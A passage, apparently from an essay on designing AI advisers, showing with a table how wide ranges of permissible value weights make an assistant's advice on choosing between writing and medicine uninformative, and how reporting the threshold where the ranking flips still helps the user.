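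An outer range that is too wide makes the adviser nearly useless. The following table extends the two-good example to wider ranges, with writing's achievement held at 4 and medicine at (4, 10):

| Permissible weights on enjoyment | Medicine is better if writing's enjoyment is below | Writing is better if its enjoyment is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 8 | 13 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 6.6 | 18 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 4.7 | 58 |
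| 0 to 1 | 4 | No amount is enough |

With weights from 0.1 to 0.9, the assistant would call the choice hard even if writing were five times as enjoyable as it is in A. An assistant with such a wide range will rarely tell a user anything she didn't know. A developer who wants to avoid imposing values on users may still be tempted to use it, because the assistant will also rarely say anything that a user could call unreasonable.

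The assistant can still help by reporting where the ranking changes. A+ has 6.5 more units of enjoyment than B and 6 fewer units of achievement, so medicine (B) ranks higher if a unit of achievement is worth more than about 1.08 units of enjoyment. This threshold is the same whatever range anyone has set. The user may not think in units, but the assistant can translate the threshold into things she knows, such as how many free evenings she would give up for a patient's recovery. With three or more goods there is no single threshold, and she would have to answer more questions before the assistant could tell her much.
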